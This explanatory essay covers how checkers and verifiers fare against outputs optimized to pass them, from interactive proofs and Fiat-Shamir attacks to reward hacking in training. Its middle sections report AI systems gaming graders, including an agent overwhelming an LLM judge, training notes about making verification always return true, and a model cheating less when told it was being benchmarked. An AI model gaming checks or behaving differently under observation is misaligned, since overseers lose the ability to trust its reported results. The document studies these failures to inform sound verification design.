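# Checking outputs that are optimized to pass: worst-case soundness and average accuracy

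## Two ways to grade a checker

A checker is any procedure that takes a piece of work and accepts or rejects it. Unit tests check computer programs, proof assistants are software that checks each step of a formal mathematical proof, and examiners check essays against a marking scheme. Increasingly, the examiner is a language model. The producer is whoever or whatever makes the work. People rely on checkers because checking is usually easier than producing, and they tend to judge a checker by its accuracy, meaning how often its verdicts are right on a sample of typical work. Theoretical computer scientists have used a much stricter standard since the 1980s, when they began to study interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a powerful, untrusted producer. They judge a checker by how well it does against the producer best able to fool it, and a checker with excellent accuracy on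 typical work can fail that standard completely.

### Completeness, false acceptance and the average

Each task, or input, has a set of correct outputs, often a large one. For example, many different programs can fix the same bug. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a mathematical treatment of how unreliable problem-solvers combine into reliable ones, describes a checker by two conditional probabilities. Completeness is the probability that the checker accepts a correct output, and the false-acceptance rate is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Neither number means much alone, because a checker that accepts everything has perfect completeness and one that rejects everything has a false-acceptance rate of zero.

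What counts as "correct" is already a decision. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, point out that a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false acceptance if the designer wanted valid reasoning, and no error at all if the designer only wanted the answer. (They say "verifier" for checker, as most of the literature does. The producer is a "prover" in work on interactive proofs and a "policy" in reinforcement learning.)

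Outputs are honest if the checker's weaknesses played no part in making them, as when a language model is used simply to solve a large collection of exam questions. For a given source of honest outputs, the average false-acceptance rate is the share of the wrong outputs that the checker accepts.

Suppose a checker with a completeness of 95% and a false-acceptance rate of 1% grades 1,000 honest outputs, of which 500 are correct. It accepts 475 of the correct outputs and rejects 495 of the wrong ones, so its accuracy is 97%. It also accepts the other 5 wrong outputs, so 475 of the 480 outputs it accepts are correct, or about 99%. Aksu derives the same figure from a rule about odds: acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is correct by the completeness divided by the false-acceptance rate. Here that ratio is 95, so odds of 1 to 1 become 95 to 1. The proof assumes that, among wrong outputs,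 the checker's errors are independent of the producer's. This may be roughly true for honest outputs, but it is false when the producer has adapted to the checker.

### The worst case, and one bad string

For the stricter standard, let a(P, x) be the probability that the checker accepts producer P's output on input x, given that the output is wrong. The worst-case rate W is the largest value of a(P, x) over all inputs and all possible producers, so it does not depend on which outputs are typical. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, sort earlier work by whether its guarantees hold for every producer strategy or on average over tasks. A checker has worst-case soundness to the extent that someone can show that W is small. Ideally W is zero, which *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) writes as a condition on all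 inputs and solutions: if the solution is wrong, the checker's score is 0. For a checker that reads a finished output once, taking the maximum over producers is the same as taking it over wrong outputs, because every string is the output of some producer. Interactive proofs extend the definition to producers that answer questions over several rounds.

If the checker in the 1,000-output example has the same 1% chance of accepting any possible wrong output, W is also 1%. W rises to 100% if there is one exception, a string that is wrong for every input but that the checker always accepts. If that string makes up one in a million of honest producers' wrong outputs, the average false-acceptance rate rises only from 1% to about 1.0001%, and accuracy stays at 97%. But a producer that replaces its 500 wrong outputs with the string gets 975 of its 1,000 outputs accepted, and fewer than half of those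 are correct.

The string is more plausible than it sounds. The cases Gupta and Joshi collect include language-model judges that approved a response consisting only of a colon.

The assumption of pure chance was also generous. Many checkers are deterministic, always giving the same output the same verdict. For these, W can only be 0 or 1, so the five false acceptances in the sample would already have determined it. Gupta and Joshi separate random errors, which do not depend on anything in the output, from systematic ones, which depend on some property such as its format or a keyword. A producer can learn to trigger only the systematic errors, though repeated attempts may still get an output through by chance.

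### Producers with a budget

Most practical checkers score 1 by this standard, which is a failing score, so the standard gives little help in choosing between them. It also matters how hard the bad string is to find, and cryptographers have a distinction for this. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), which designs interactive proofs for overseeing AI systems, uses "statistical" soundness for a guarantee against cheating provers with unlimited computing power and "computational" soundness for one that covers only provers running in polynomial time. A prover runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

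More generally, let W(B) be the largest value of a(P, x) over all inputs and all producers that spend at most B, where B counts computing steps or attempts. This budget-limited rate lies between the other two. Call the honest producer H and the average rate A. A is a weighted mean of a(H, x) over the inputs, with more weight on inputs where H is wrong more often, and a mean cannot exceed its largest term. So there is at least one input on which a(H, x) is A or more. If H costs no more than B to run, H is among the producers over which W(B) takes its maximum, and W(B) is therefore at least A. Every producer within the budget is also a producer, so W(B) is at most W:

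A ≤ W(B) ≤ W

The left-hand inequality can fail if the budget is too small even for honest work, so the proviso is needed. The budget also has to include the search for the output. Printing a known bad string takes almost no effort, so if the search were not counted, W(B) would equal W even at a very small budget. In practice, this means a budget-limited guarantee can expire, because once somebody publishes the string, every later producer can look it up.

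The two standards can also be mixed by requiring soundness in the worst case over outputs but only on average over inputs. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, study how to learn a checker for step-by-step solutions from examples. Their "simple" checker has a small error rate on solutions from a fixed distribution. Their "trustable" checker meets the mixed standard, because on most problems it accepts no faulty solution. They introduce it because the simple guarantee fails in ordinary use. When a checker rejects the fifth step of a reasoning model's solution, the natural reaction is to replace that step and resubmit until something passes. The guarantee then no longer holds, both because the checker is queried repeatedly and because the revised solutions no longer come from the distribution on which it was measured.

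The stronger guarantee can make a checker harder to learn. For a finite set of candidate checkers, Balcan and colleagues show that the simple kind needs a number of training examples that grows with the logarithm of the set's size. The same holds for the trustable kind if each problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner gets all of them. If each problem has many correct solutions and the learner gets one at random, the number of examples can grow in proportion to the set's size. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) finds a similar gap when examples arrive one at a time. With 1,024 candidates, a learner that may err in both directions can learn with on the order of ten mistakes, while a learner that must never accept a wrong solution can be forced to reject correct solutions 1,023 times.

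### How a producer comes to optimize against a checker

This would matter little if producers kept making honest outputs. They commonly stop in one of three ways, only one of which requires anyone to intend to deceive.

Selection is the most innocent way to produce outputs optimized to pass a checker. An engineer draws a hundred answers from a model and keeps the ones the checker accepts. Each answer was an honest attempt, but any wrong answers that remain have errors the checker misses. The model and the selection step together are an optimizing producer, even though neither would be one alone.

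Training a producer on the checker's verdict puts it under the same pressure. In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in simulated environments, the developers used their checker as the training reward. On some search tasks, the agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its answers, which overwhelmed the language model that did part of the grading and led it to accept wrong answers. The developers stopped the exploit by adding a style check. Human checkers are no safer in principle. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a simulated claw that learned to hover in front of a ball, which the person watching mistook for a successful grasp. The claw had no concept of a person to fool. Rogero explains that simple learning algorithms found such behaviour more or less by accident, and training kept it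 because it scored well.

In deliberate deception, the producer has some idea of how the checker works and chooses an output because it will pass. The intent may come from outside. Zhang and colleagues ran two stress tests in which they instructed a language model to defend a wrong answer, and the model acting as checker rejected most of these defences. Intent may also appear in the producer's own reasoning. Rogero reproduces working notes that OpenAI models wrote during training, including "We can circumvent verify to always return true." How much intent such notes show is debatable. In a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman that Rogero cites, 72% of the episodes in which a model exploited the grading contained an explicit rationale, and Thaman's interpretation is that models often present the exploit to themselves as legitimate problem-solving. Intent doesn't affect the three rates, since a false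 acceptance counts the same whatever caused it.

### Training on verifiable rewards

Most of the current evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Gupta and Joshi trace the term to Tülu 3, a published recipe for training language models, and its popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In RLVR, a model writes a group of responses to a problem. A program compares each final answer with a key, or runs the submitted code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes responses that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. In the most common version, each response is weighted by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. If the checker accepts two responses out of eight, the average is 0.25, so each accepted response gets a weight of about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. Gupta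 and Joshi note that the method amplifies whatever the checker accepts. If one of the two accepted responses is wrong, it gets the same +1.7.

Reward hacking means earning reward through flaws in the checker instead of doing the task. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applies a stricter test, which goes back to 2022 work by Skalse and colleagues. Under this test, a training run shows reward hacking if the acceptance rate rises while the correctness rate falls between an earlier and a later moment. All three cases in the paper had exploitative outputs at the start, but in one of them acceptance and correctness rose together throughout, so the stricter test found no hacking there. Researchers also disagree about where hacking comes from. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts. In the first, the model already has the habit before this training, which is fairly robust to the checker's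 errors. In the second, training actively amplifies those errors.

### Why honest test sets miss the worst case

We cannot estimate W by testing the checker on more honest outputs. In the running example, the bad string makes up one in a million wrong outputs, so a test set with 500 wrong outputs has about one chance in 2,000 of containing it. A test set with a million wrong outputs would still miss it more than a third of the time. An honest producer may even never write the string. Two checkers that differ only on that string would then return identical verdicts on every test output, so no statistic computed from those verdicts could distinguish them, even if one has a W of 1% and the other a W of 100%.

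A string that never comes up can be ignored only as long as the producer stays honest. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) survey roughly 150 checkers for robot behaviour. They find that every agreement rate they collected came from candidates that nobody had optimized against the checker. They consider an average error rate good enough for ranking robots or sorting data. If a checker serves as a training reward, search must also be unable to reach any region of inputs where its score is wrong, because training drives the producer towards such regions. *Maestro Order* (2026), the engineering companion to Aksu's theory, makes it a working rule never to trust accuracy on benign outputs by itself, and to expect false acceptance to rise as producers discover what gets through. Gupta and Joshi suspect that audits on fixed outputs understate the problem, but say that nobody has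 yet measured this directly during training.

Testing the producer instead can mislead, because the producer may behave differently under test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a tentative forum post based on a couple of days' work, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt models into shortcuts. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark. Its predecessor's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The general trend may well be good, since Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That improvement in producers does not change the checkers' worst-case rates.

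A successful attack on a checker proves that W is at least as high as the attack's success rate, but a failed one shows only that this attacker found nothing with this budget. An upper bound on W has to come from how the checker works. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organizer who wants to know whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. The schedule must satisfy J requirements, and the organizer picks one at random to check after receiving the schedule. If there is any conflict, the check exposes it with probability at least 1/J, however the producer arranged the schedule. With 20 requirements, W is at most 95%. This bound is weak, but it holds against every producer, and better-designed checks have much lower bounds. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) reports six families of tasks for AI agents, each with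 a mathematical proof that the chance of accepting a false claim is below one in eight million against any strategy.

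## Soundness against every prover in interactive proofs

Bounds that hold against every producer go back to 1985, when Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs. The producer has unlimited computing power, and its only disadvantage is that it cannot predict the checker's coin tosses.

### The definition and the order of its quantifiers

*Lecture 12* (Gozon and Tian, 2026), from the notes for an MIT course taught by Goldwasser and Orr Paradise, gives an example with two graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. The producer claims that no relabelling of the points turns one graph into the other. A short written proof of this is hard to find because there are so many possible relabellings. Instead, the checker tosses a coin to pick one of the graphs, shuffles its labels, sends the result to the producer and asks which graph it came from. If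 the claim is true, a powerful enough producer can always tell. If the claim is false, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so the producer can only guess. The probability that a false claim passes 20 rounds with fresh coins is less than one in a million, however clever the producer is.

In general, a checker V for some set of true claims has to run in time polynomial in the length of the claim and meet two conditions:

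- Completeness: there is a producer P* such that, for every true claim x, V accepts x from P* with probability 1.
- Soundness: for every false claim x and every producer P, V accepts x from P with probability at most s.

The second condition requires that the worst-case rate W be at most s, the soundness error. If the claim is "y is the correct output for this input", soundness covers every wrong y.

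The definition introduces V first, so a single checker has to work against every producer, including those whose designers have studied its code. If the order were reversed, the condition would only require that for every producer there is some checker that catches it. This much weaker condition is roughly what developers meet when they patch each exploit after it turns up.

The definition fixes the worst claim and the worst producer before taking the probability over the checker's coin tosses, so a high error rate on a rare bad claim can't be averaged away. The producer must also be fixed before the coins. If the definition instead required that, for most sequences of coin tosses, no producer would succeed, the graph test would fail completely, because for any particular sequence there is a producer that happens to give the matching answers.

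This probability is taken over the checker's coin tosses alone. The producer may toss coins too, but that doesn't help it, because a randomized producer is a mixture of deterministic ones, and the best of those does at least as well. The checker does need coins. Gozon and Tian point out that if it tossed none, the producer could work out its questions in advance and simulate the whole conversation, so the exchange would add nothing to an ordinary written proof.

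### How much a weak checker can check

Problems whose solutions have short written proofs make up the class NP. For example, a completed Sudoku grid is a proof that anyone can check quickly. A checker that can also question the prover and toss coins can verify answers to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the problem's size, even if the computation takes exponentially long. Adi Shamir proved this result, known as IP = PSPACE, building on a technique that Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1990. PSPACE includes questions like "is there a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move that wins?", continued for many turns. Nobody knows how to write short proofs for all such questions.

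One half of the equality is easy to prove. A computer with polynomial memory can find a producer's best strategy by trying every possible conversation in turn, so every problem with an interactive proof is in PSPACE. Proving the other half requires a protocol for the hardest problems in PSPACE.

Gozon and Tian's very informal version of the theorem is that we can efficiently verify the solution to any problem we could ever dream of solving. They caution that completeness guarantees that an honest producer exists, but not that anybody knows how to compute its answers, which may take exponential time. The proofs consist of polynomial coefficients, which look nothing like the text that language models learn from.

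### The sum-check protocol on a small example

The technique from 1990, the sum-check protocol, lets a checker confirm the sum of a polynomial over all inputs of zeros and ones without adding up the terms. Take

g(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ + 2x₁

with arithmetic modulo 101, so that only the numbers 0 to 100 exist and results wrap around after 100. Mathematicians call this the field of 101 elements. The four inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) give 0, 0, 2 and 3, so the true sum is 5.

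An honest producer claims 5 and sends the polynomial g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 2X + 3X = 5X, which sums over x₂ and leaves the first variable open. The checker confirms that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. It then picks a random number r₁ from the field, say 10, and announces it. The polynomial equals 50 at 10, so the producer must now show that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 50. It sends g(10, X) = 10X + 20. The values at 0 and 1 are 20 and 30, which add up to 50. The checker picks a second random number r₂, say 7, where this polynomial equals 90. Finally, it computes g(10, 7) = 70 + 20 = 90 itself and accepts because the two values match.

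Suppose the producer claims that the sum is 6. The honest message, 5X, would fail the first check, so the producer has to send another polynomial, such as 6X, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 6. But 6X and 5X agree at only one of the 101 points, X = 0. If r₁ is 0, the producer's next claim is true and it can finish honestly. If r₁ is 10, it has to defend the claim that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) is 60 when the real value is 50. It can try 20X + 20, which passes the check at 0 and 1 but agrees with the true polynomial, 10X + 20, only at 0. If r₂ is 7, the producer's polynomial gives 160, which is 59 modulo 101. The checker computes the true value, 90, and rejects.

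Choosing a different lie doesn't help much. The producer can move the point of agreement, but two different lines never agree at more than one point. At best, it has one chance in 101 in each of the two rounds, for an overall chance of 201/10,201, or about 1.97%.

The same argument gives a general bound. Let g have n variables and degree at most d in each, and let |F| be the number of elements in the field. If the claim at the start of a round is false, the honest polynomial would fail the check, so the producer has to send a different one. The difference between the two is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d, which is zero at no more than d points. The random number hits one of those points with probability at most d/|F|. Otherwise the next round also starts with a false claim, and if the producer is never lucky, the checker's own evaluation of g exposes the lie. Adding up the chances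 over n rounds gives

s ≤ nd/|F|

which is 2/101, or about 1.98%, in the example. In a field of about 2⁶¹ elements the bound falls below 10⁻¹⁸. The checker also has to reject any message of degree above d, because a polynomial of high enough degree could carry a false sum and still agree with the honest one almost everywhere.

The protocol saves hardly any work with two variables, but with 50, direct addition takes about 10¹⁵ evaluations of g, while the checker needs 50 short rounds and one evaluation. A random check can easily miss a conflict in the conference schedule because the conflict affects only one place, but a false claim about a sum changes the polynomial at all but a few points, so the checker can detect it at almost any point.

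Sums like this can also represent logical formulas. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "a and b" becomes the product ab, and "not a" becomes 1 − a. A formula then becomes a polynomial whose sum over all inputs of 0s and 1s is the number of those inputs that make it true. Shamir's extension handles formulas that alternate "for every" and "there is", using an extra step to keep the polynomial's degree from doubling with each one.

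### Coins that come after the commitment

The producer must send its polynomial before it learns r₁. Suppose it knew in advance that r₁ would be 10. It could send 90X + 59. The values at 0 and 1 are 59 and 149, which add up to 208, or 6 modulo 101, so this polynomial passes the first check. At 10 it gives 959, which is 50 modulo 101, the same value the honest polynomial gives. The remaining rounds then test a true claim, so the producer can answer them honestly and its false sum is certain to be accepted.

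So the producer must commit to each message before it sees the coins that will test that message. The coins don't have to stay secret afterwards, and in the sum-check protocol the checker announces each one immediately. In a fixed test suite for software, by contrast, the tests exist before the program does, and a producer that has seen them can write code that handles only those cases.

A checker can also lower its error by repeating the protocol with fresh randomness and accepting only if every run passes. The bound s applies to each run regardless of earlier runs, so the error after k runs is at most sᵏ against every producer. Over the field of 101 elements, eleven runs bring the error below 10⁻¹⁸. Rerunning an ordinary checker does not help against a bad string that it always accepts. Using several different graders helps only if no single bad output passes all of them.

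### Limited producers and the Fiat–Shamir transformation

Many practical systems give up soundness against producers with unlimited computing power. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) describes a student who locks 100 homework answers in separate boxes before the professor picks 10 at random to grade. If half the answers are wrong, the chance that all 10 picks are right is about one in 1,700. If only 10 are wrong, the chance is about a third, so the professor learns that most answers are right but not that all of them are. In software, the student commits to each answer with a hash function, which scrambles data into a short, random-looking string that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. The student publishes the hashes, and anyone can later check that a revealed answer matches its hash. With unlimited time, the student could find a different answer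 with the same hash and swap it in, so the system has only computational soundness.

In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir used hash functions to remove the conversation as well. A hash of everything said so far replaces the checker's coin flips. In the sum-check example, r₁ would be the hash of the claim and the first message, reduced to a number from 0 to 100. The producer can then write out the whole exchange alone and publish it, and anyone can check it later without asking questions. Blockchains rely on this because they run slowly, so untrusted outside computers do most of the computation and must supply a proof with each result.

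This helps the producer, because it now sees each challenge before anyone else does. If the challenge is unfavourable, it can discard the message and try another. There are 101 possible first messages consistent with the false sum of 6, and all but one of them agree with the honest polynomial somewhere. If the hash behaves randomly, the chance that at least one message gets a favourable challenge is about 63%, and the producer has a similar set of tries in the second round. Roughly speaking, a producer that can compute t hashes multiplies its chance of success by t, so soundness after the transformation always depends on how many hashes the producer can compute. With 10¹⁸ hashes, a producer would have a fair chance of success even in the field of 2⁶¹ elements, which is ample when the checker chooses its challenges at random.

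David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved in 1996 that the transformation is secure in the random oracle model, in which the hash is a truly random function. Anyone can look up its values, but it has no description shorter than the full list of them. A real hash function is a short, public program, and cryptographers generally assumed that this difference would not matter in practice.

### Proving false statements

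Researchers found in the early 2000s that it can matter, but only for protocols they had built to fail. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed in *How to Prove False Statements* that it also matters for a proof system in commercial use. They attacked a version of the GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum, in which a producer proves that a given program returns a certain output on some secret input.

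According to Quanta Magazine, the non-interactive version hashes the program, then uses further hashes to choose which steps of the computation to inspect. The researchers found an attack that works with any hash function. They wrote a program that takes its own hash as the secret input, computes which steps will be inspected, and arranges its internal workings so that those steps look right. They could also hide this program inside another one without changing what the other one does. For instance, a doctored homework-grading program gives every student the same grade as the original, but a student with wrong answers can use it to "prove" that it marked them correct.

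Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, reduce the idea to a toy protocol. The checker accepts if the producer's program outputs either the claimed result or the checker's random challenge. The second option is harmless if the challenge comes from real coin flips, because nobody can write a program that predicts them. But if a hash replaces the coins, the producer can pass by submitting a program that computes the hash. They explain that the 1996 proof doesn't prevent this, again because of the order of quantifiers. The proof fixes the protocol before introducing the random function, so the program being checked has no access to that function. In practice, the hash function is public before the producer writes the program.

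Polyhedra quickly patched its vulnerable system, basing the fix on a change the researchers had suggested. Restricting programs so that they cannot compute the hash would also block the attack, but Arnon and Yogev consider this highly impractical in general, because hash functions are designed to be simple and proof systems exist to check large computations. They propose making the producer solve a slow puzzle before each challenge. The checker only has to confirm the solution, but a program would have to do the slow work itself to predict the challenge. They prove this version secure only for three-message protocols, in an idealized model where the known attacks break the standard version. They say that attacks outside the model remain possible.

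Researchers disagree about how much the result matters in practice. Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, considers it exciting theory that extends a known problem to slightly less contrived cases. He doesn't expect it to break real systems, but he thinks it rules out any general proof that the transformation is secure. Justin Thaler of Georgetown University told Quanta Magazine that people are unlikely to choose programs containing the malicious part, because others would be more efficient, and that in the near term he worries more about ordinary implementation bugs. Ran Canetti of Boston University takes the attack more seriously, because programmers often modify code to run on other systems and an attacker could slip the malicious part in unnoticed. *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025), a post on a cryptography blog, says more bluntly that the idealized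 models themselves can make people confident in schemes that are completely insecure.

Later work supports the more worried view. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extends the attack to proof systems that generate the statement by running a program, a common design in which the program often comes from an adversary. The attack affects variants of two published systems, Spartan and Aurora. The paper also proposes computing the first challenge from the generated statement instead of from the program, and gives a proof for this remedy. None of these attacks works on the interactive versions, where the coins have not yet been tossed when the producer writes its program.

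### Models that prove their own answers

A sound checker is of little use with a language model that cannot supply the proofs. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) set out to train models that can. They call a model β-Self-Proving if, on an input drawn from some distribution, it gives an answer and convinces a fixed checker V with probability at least β. The model's success is averaged over inputs, because nobody can expect a trained network to prove every answer, while V's soundness holds for every input and every model. The paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2025 as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, a title that refers to these two guarantees.

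A Self-Proving model is also correct on average. V accepts the model's answer with probability at least β, and the probability that the answer is wrong and V accepts it is at most s. So β ≤ Pr[right] + s, and the model is right with probability at least β − s. Unlike an ordinary accuracy score, V also lets the user test each particular answer. If V rejects an answer, the user can ask again or find a better model.

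The soundness error s is a false-acceptance rate, so it bounds the share of wrong answers that V accepts. The share of accepted answers that are wrong also depends on how often the model is right, but when s is 10⁻¹⁸, both shares are negligible for any model accurate enough to be useful.

The first of the two training methods, Transcript Learning, uses records of conversations in which V accepted. The model learns to predict the producer's side of each record, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The records can come from an honest producer, if one is available and fast enough. *Lecture 13* (Zhao and Kang, 2026), notes from the same MIT course, explains why a model would still be useful in that case. An honest producer has to handle every input, including the hardest, while a model only has to handle those that come up, and may take less computation to run. Records can also be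 made by choosing a proof first and constructing a problem to fit it, although the model may then learn patterns specific to that construction.

Amit and colleagues prove that, given enough records, Transcript Learning reaches any success rate the network is capable of. The number of records needed grows with the square of the length of the producer's messages. The theorem assumes that the training objective has a simple shape with no false peaks, an assumption that real neural networks do not satisfy.

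The second method, Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF), needs no records. The model answers a question and converses with a simulated copy of V, and training makes the conversations that V accepts more likely. Amit and colleagues prove that the average update points in the direction that most increases V's acceptance rate. If V never accepts anything at the start, the model has nothing to learn from, so it usually needs some Transcript Learning first.

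RLVF is close to the training that leads to reward hacking elsewhere. Amit and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as an implementation of it, with an added term that keeps the model near its starting point. In their setup, the learner has V's complete code. This is safe if the checker passes wrong answers with probability at most s, however the producer arrives at them. There is then almost nothing to exploit, and a rising acceptance rate must mean a rising rate of correct answers, to within s.

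Both methods were tested on the small problem of finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, x₁ and x₂, up to 10,000. To prove an answer d, the model must also give two integers z₁ and z₂ such that z₁x₁ + z₂x₂ = d. The checker confirms this equation and confirms that d divides both numbers. For 48 and 30, the proof that the answer is 6 is 2 × 48 − 3 × 30 = 6. A false claim of 3 has no proof, because every combination of 48 and 30 is a multiple of 6, and a false claim of 12 fails because 12 does not divide 30. No wrong answer can pass, so s is exactly 0.

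The model was a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, but a very small one with 6.3 million parameters. Amit and colleagues tested it on 1,000 pairs of numbers that it had not seen in training:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no proofs | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | about 78% |
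| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

With plain Transcript Learning, the model gave correct answers that it failed to prove on more than a third of the pairs, so accuracy and the ability to prove are separate skills. RLVF helped, but it took four million training steps, starting from a model that could prove fewer than half its answers, while the other two proof-trained models took 100,000. In the best version, the training records included the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to compute the proof. Models trained this way also proved answers for pairs that need more steps than the records showed, so they had learned more than how to copy the arithmetic.

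This shows that a network can learn to produce proofs for a sound checker. It provides little evidence about interaction, because the checker sends the prover no questions and uses no randomness. Each new skill would also require its own checker and, with the current methods, its own model.

### The need for an exact definition

Every result so far assumes a mathematically exact definition of a correct output. Without one, "for every wrong output" has no meaning and nobody can prove a bound. Amit and colleagues also cover tasks that have many correct answers or accept approximate ones, such as a count of the primes below some number to within a fixed margin. But somebody still has to specify the margin, write the checker and prove it sound by hand.

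Gozon and Tian give what to say to one's professor as an example of a question outside this theory, and an interactive proof does not help turn such a question into a formal statement. The classical theory also assumes a checker that executes every check exactly, as Zhang and colleagues note. That assumption no longer holds when the algorithm is replaced by a trained network, as in most prover–verifier games, or by a person. Even with an exact checker, the statement proved may differ from the one that matters. For example, a student can use the interactive GKR protocol to prove that a grading program marked their homework correct, but the proof is valid even if the program marks wrong answers as correct.

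## What selection does to an imperfect checker

Most checkers in use have a measured false-acceptance rate but no proof that covers every producer. How far people can rely on that rate depends on how often the producer's outputs are correct before checking and how many outputs it can try before somebody keeps one.

### Bayes' theorem and rare correct answers

The odds rule that Aksu uses follows from Bayes' theorem. The chance that an accepted output is right is P(accepted | right) × P(right) / P(accepted), where the vertical bar means "given that". The chance that it is wrong is the same expression with "wrong" in place of "right". Dividing one by the other removes P(accepted):

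P(right | accepted) / P(wrong | accepted) = [P(accepted | right) / P(accepted | wrong)] × [P(right) / P(wrong)]

The first bracket is completeness divided by the false-acceptance rate, and the second is the odds before the check.

The earlier checker has a completeness of 95% and a false-acceptance rate of 1%. Suppose the tasks get harder, and the producer is right only once in 1,000 tries instead of half the time. In 100,000 attempts, 95 of the 100 right answers pass, along with 999 of the 99,900 wrong ones, so only about 8.7% of accepted answers are right. Yet the checker's accuracy rises from 97% to 99%, because nearly all the answers it checks are wrong and it rejects 99% of wrong answers.

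More checks can make up for a poor producer if the checks' errors are independent. A second check with the same rates raises the 8.7% to 90%, and a third raises it to 99.9%. Aksu proves that the number of checks needed grows only logarithmically as the target error shrinks.

Real checkers tend to make the same mistakes, though. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analysed the verdicts of eight language-model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems. On average, a judge accepted about 51% of the wrong answers. Six or more judges accepted the same wrong answer in a third of cases, compared with the roughly 15% expected if they had erred independently at that rate. Taking a majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the acceptance of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%. The ratio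 in the odds rule fell from 1.84 to 1.79, making acceptance slightly weaker evidence that an answer was right. On graduate-level science questions, where the judges shared fewer mistakes, taking nine verdicts did help, cutting the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

### Retries, and flaws that need finding only once

If each wrong attempt has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 100 passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 500 attempts, it is 99%. With the sum-check protocol's error of 10⁻¹⁸, the chance that at least one of a billion attempts at a false claim passes is at most one in a billion, whoever makes the attempts.

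Suppose the producer keeps trying and submits the first answer that passes. Let q be the chance that one attempt passes, and c the chance that it is right and passes. Iyengar shows that the chance of having submitted a right answer within N attempts is

(c/q) × (1 − (1 − q)ᴺ)

The first factor, c/q, is the share of accepted answers that are right, and it does not depend on N. The second is the chance that anything has passed, which approaches 1 as N grows. For the producer that is right once in 1,000 tries, c/q is still 8.7%. After 100 attempts, it has submitted a right answer with probability 5.8% and a wrong one with probability 61%. After 500, the probabilities are 8.6% and 91%. On average, it takes about 91 attempts for any answer to pass and more than 1,000 for a right answer to pass.

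All this assumes that the checker's errors are independent. If a flaw makes the checker accept the same wrong output every time, the producer has to find it only once. Suppose one in 100 wrong outputs hits such a flaw. A producer with no memory needs about 100 wrong attempts per task to get one through. A producer that keeps track of what passed and can reuse it on other tasks needs about 100 in total, and after that every wrong answer it submits passes.

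How useful a flaw is to a producer depends on how widely it applies. Gupta and Joshi report an answer checker that accepted results off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. To exploit that flaw, a producer still has to get close to the correct answer. Some language-model judges approved a bare colon, which a producer can submit without working on the problem.

### The cap on resampling

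Resampling means drawing answers from a language model until one passes a checker. It is attractive because it seems to let a cheaper, weaker model match a stronger one if it tries often enough. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*, argue that it cannot do so in general. More draws don't help tell right answers from wrong ones among those that pass, so accuracy on a task cannot exceed the share of passing outputs that are right, however large the budget. If a stronger model's accuracy on a single attempt is higher than that share, the weaker model cannot match it by resampling.

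A 2024 study measured the limit on how accurate a model can become through repeated attempts when the checker accepts some wrong programs. It used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises, with their original unit tests as the checker and the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as the reference. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Passing programs from weaker models were more often wrong, and many of these models could not have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, even with unlimited attempts. Newer models have since overtaken all of them, but the argument applies to any checker that accepts some wrong outputs.

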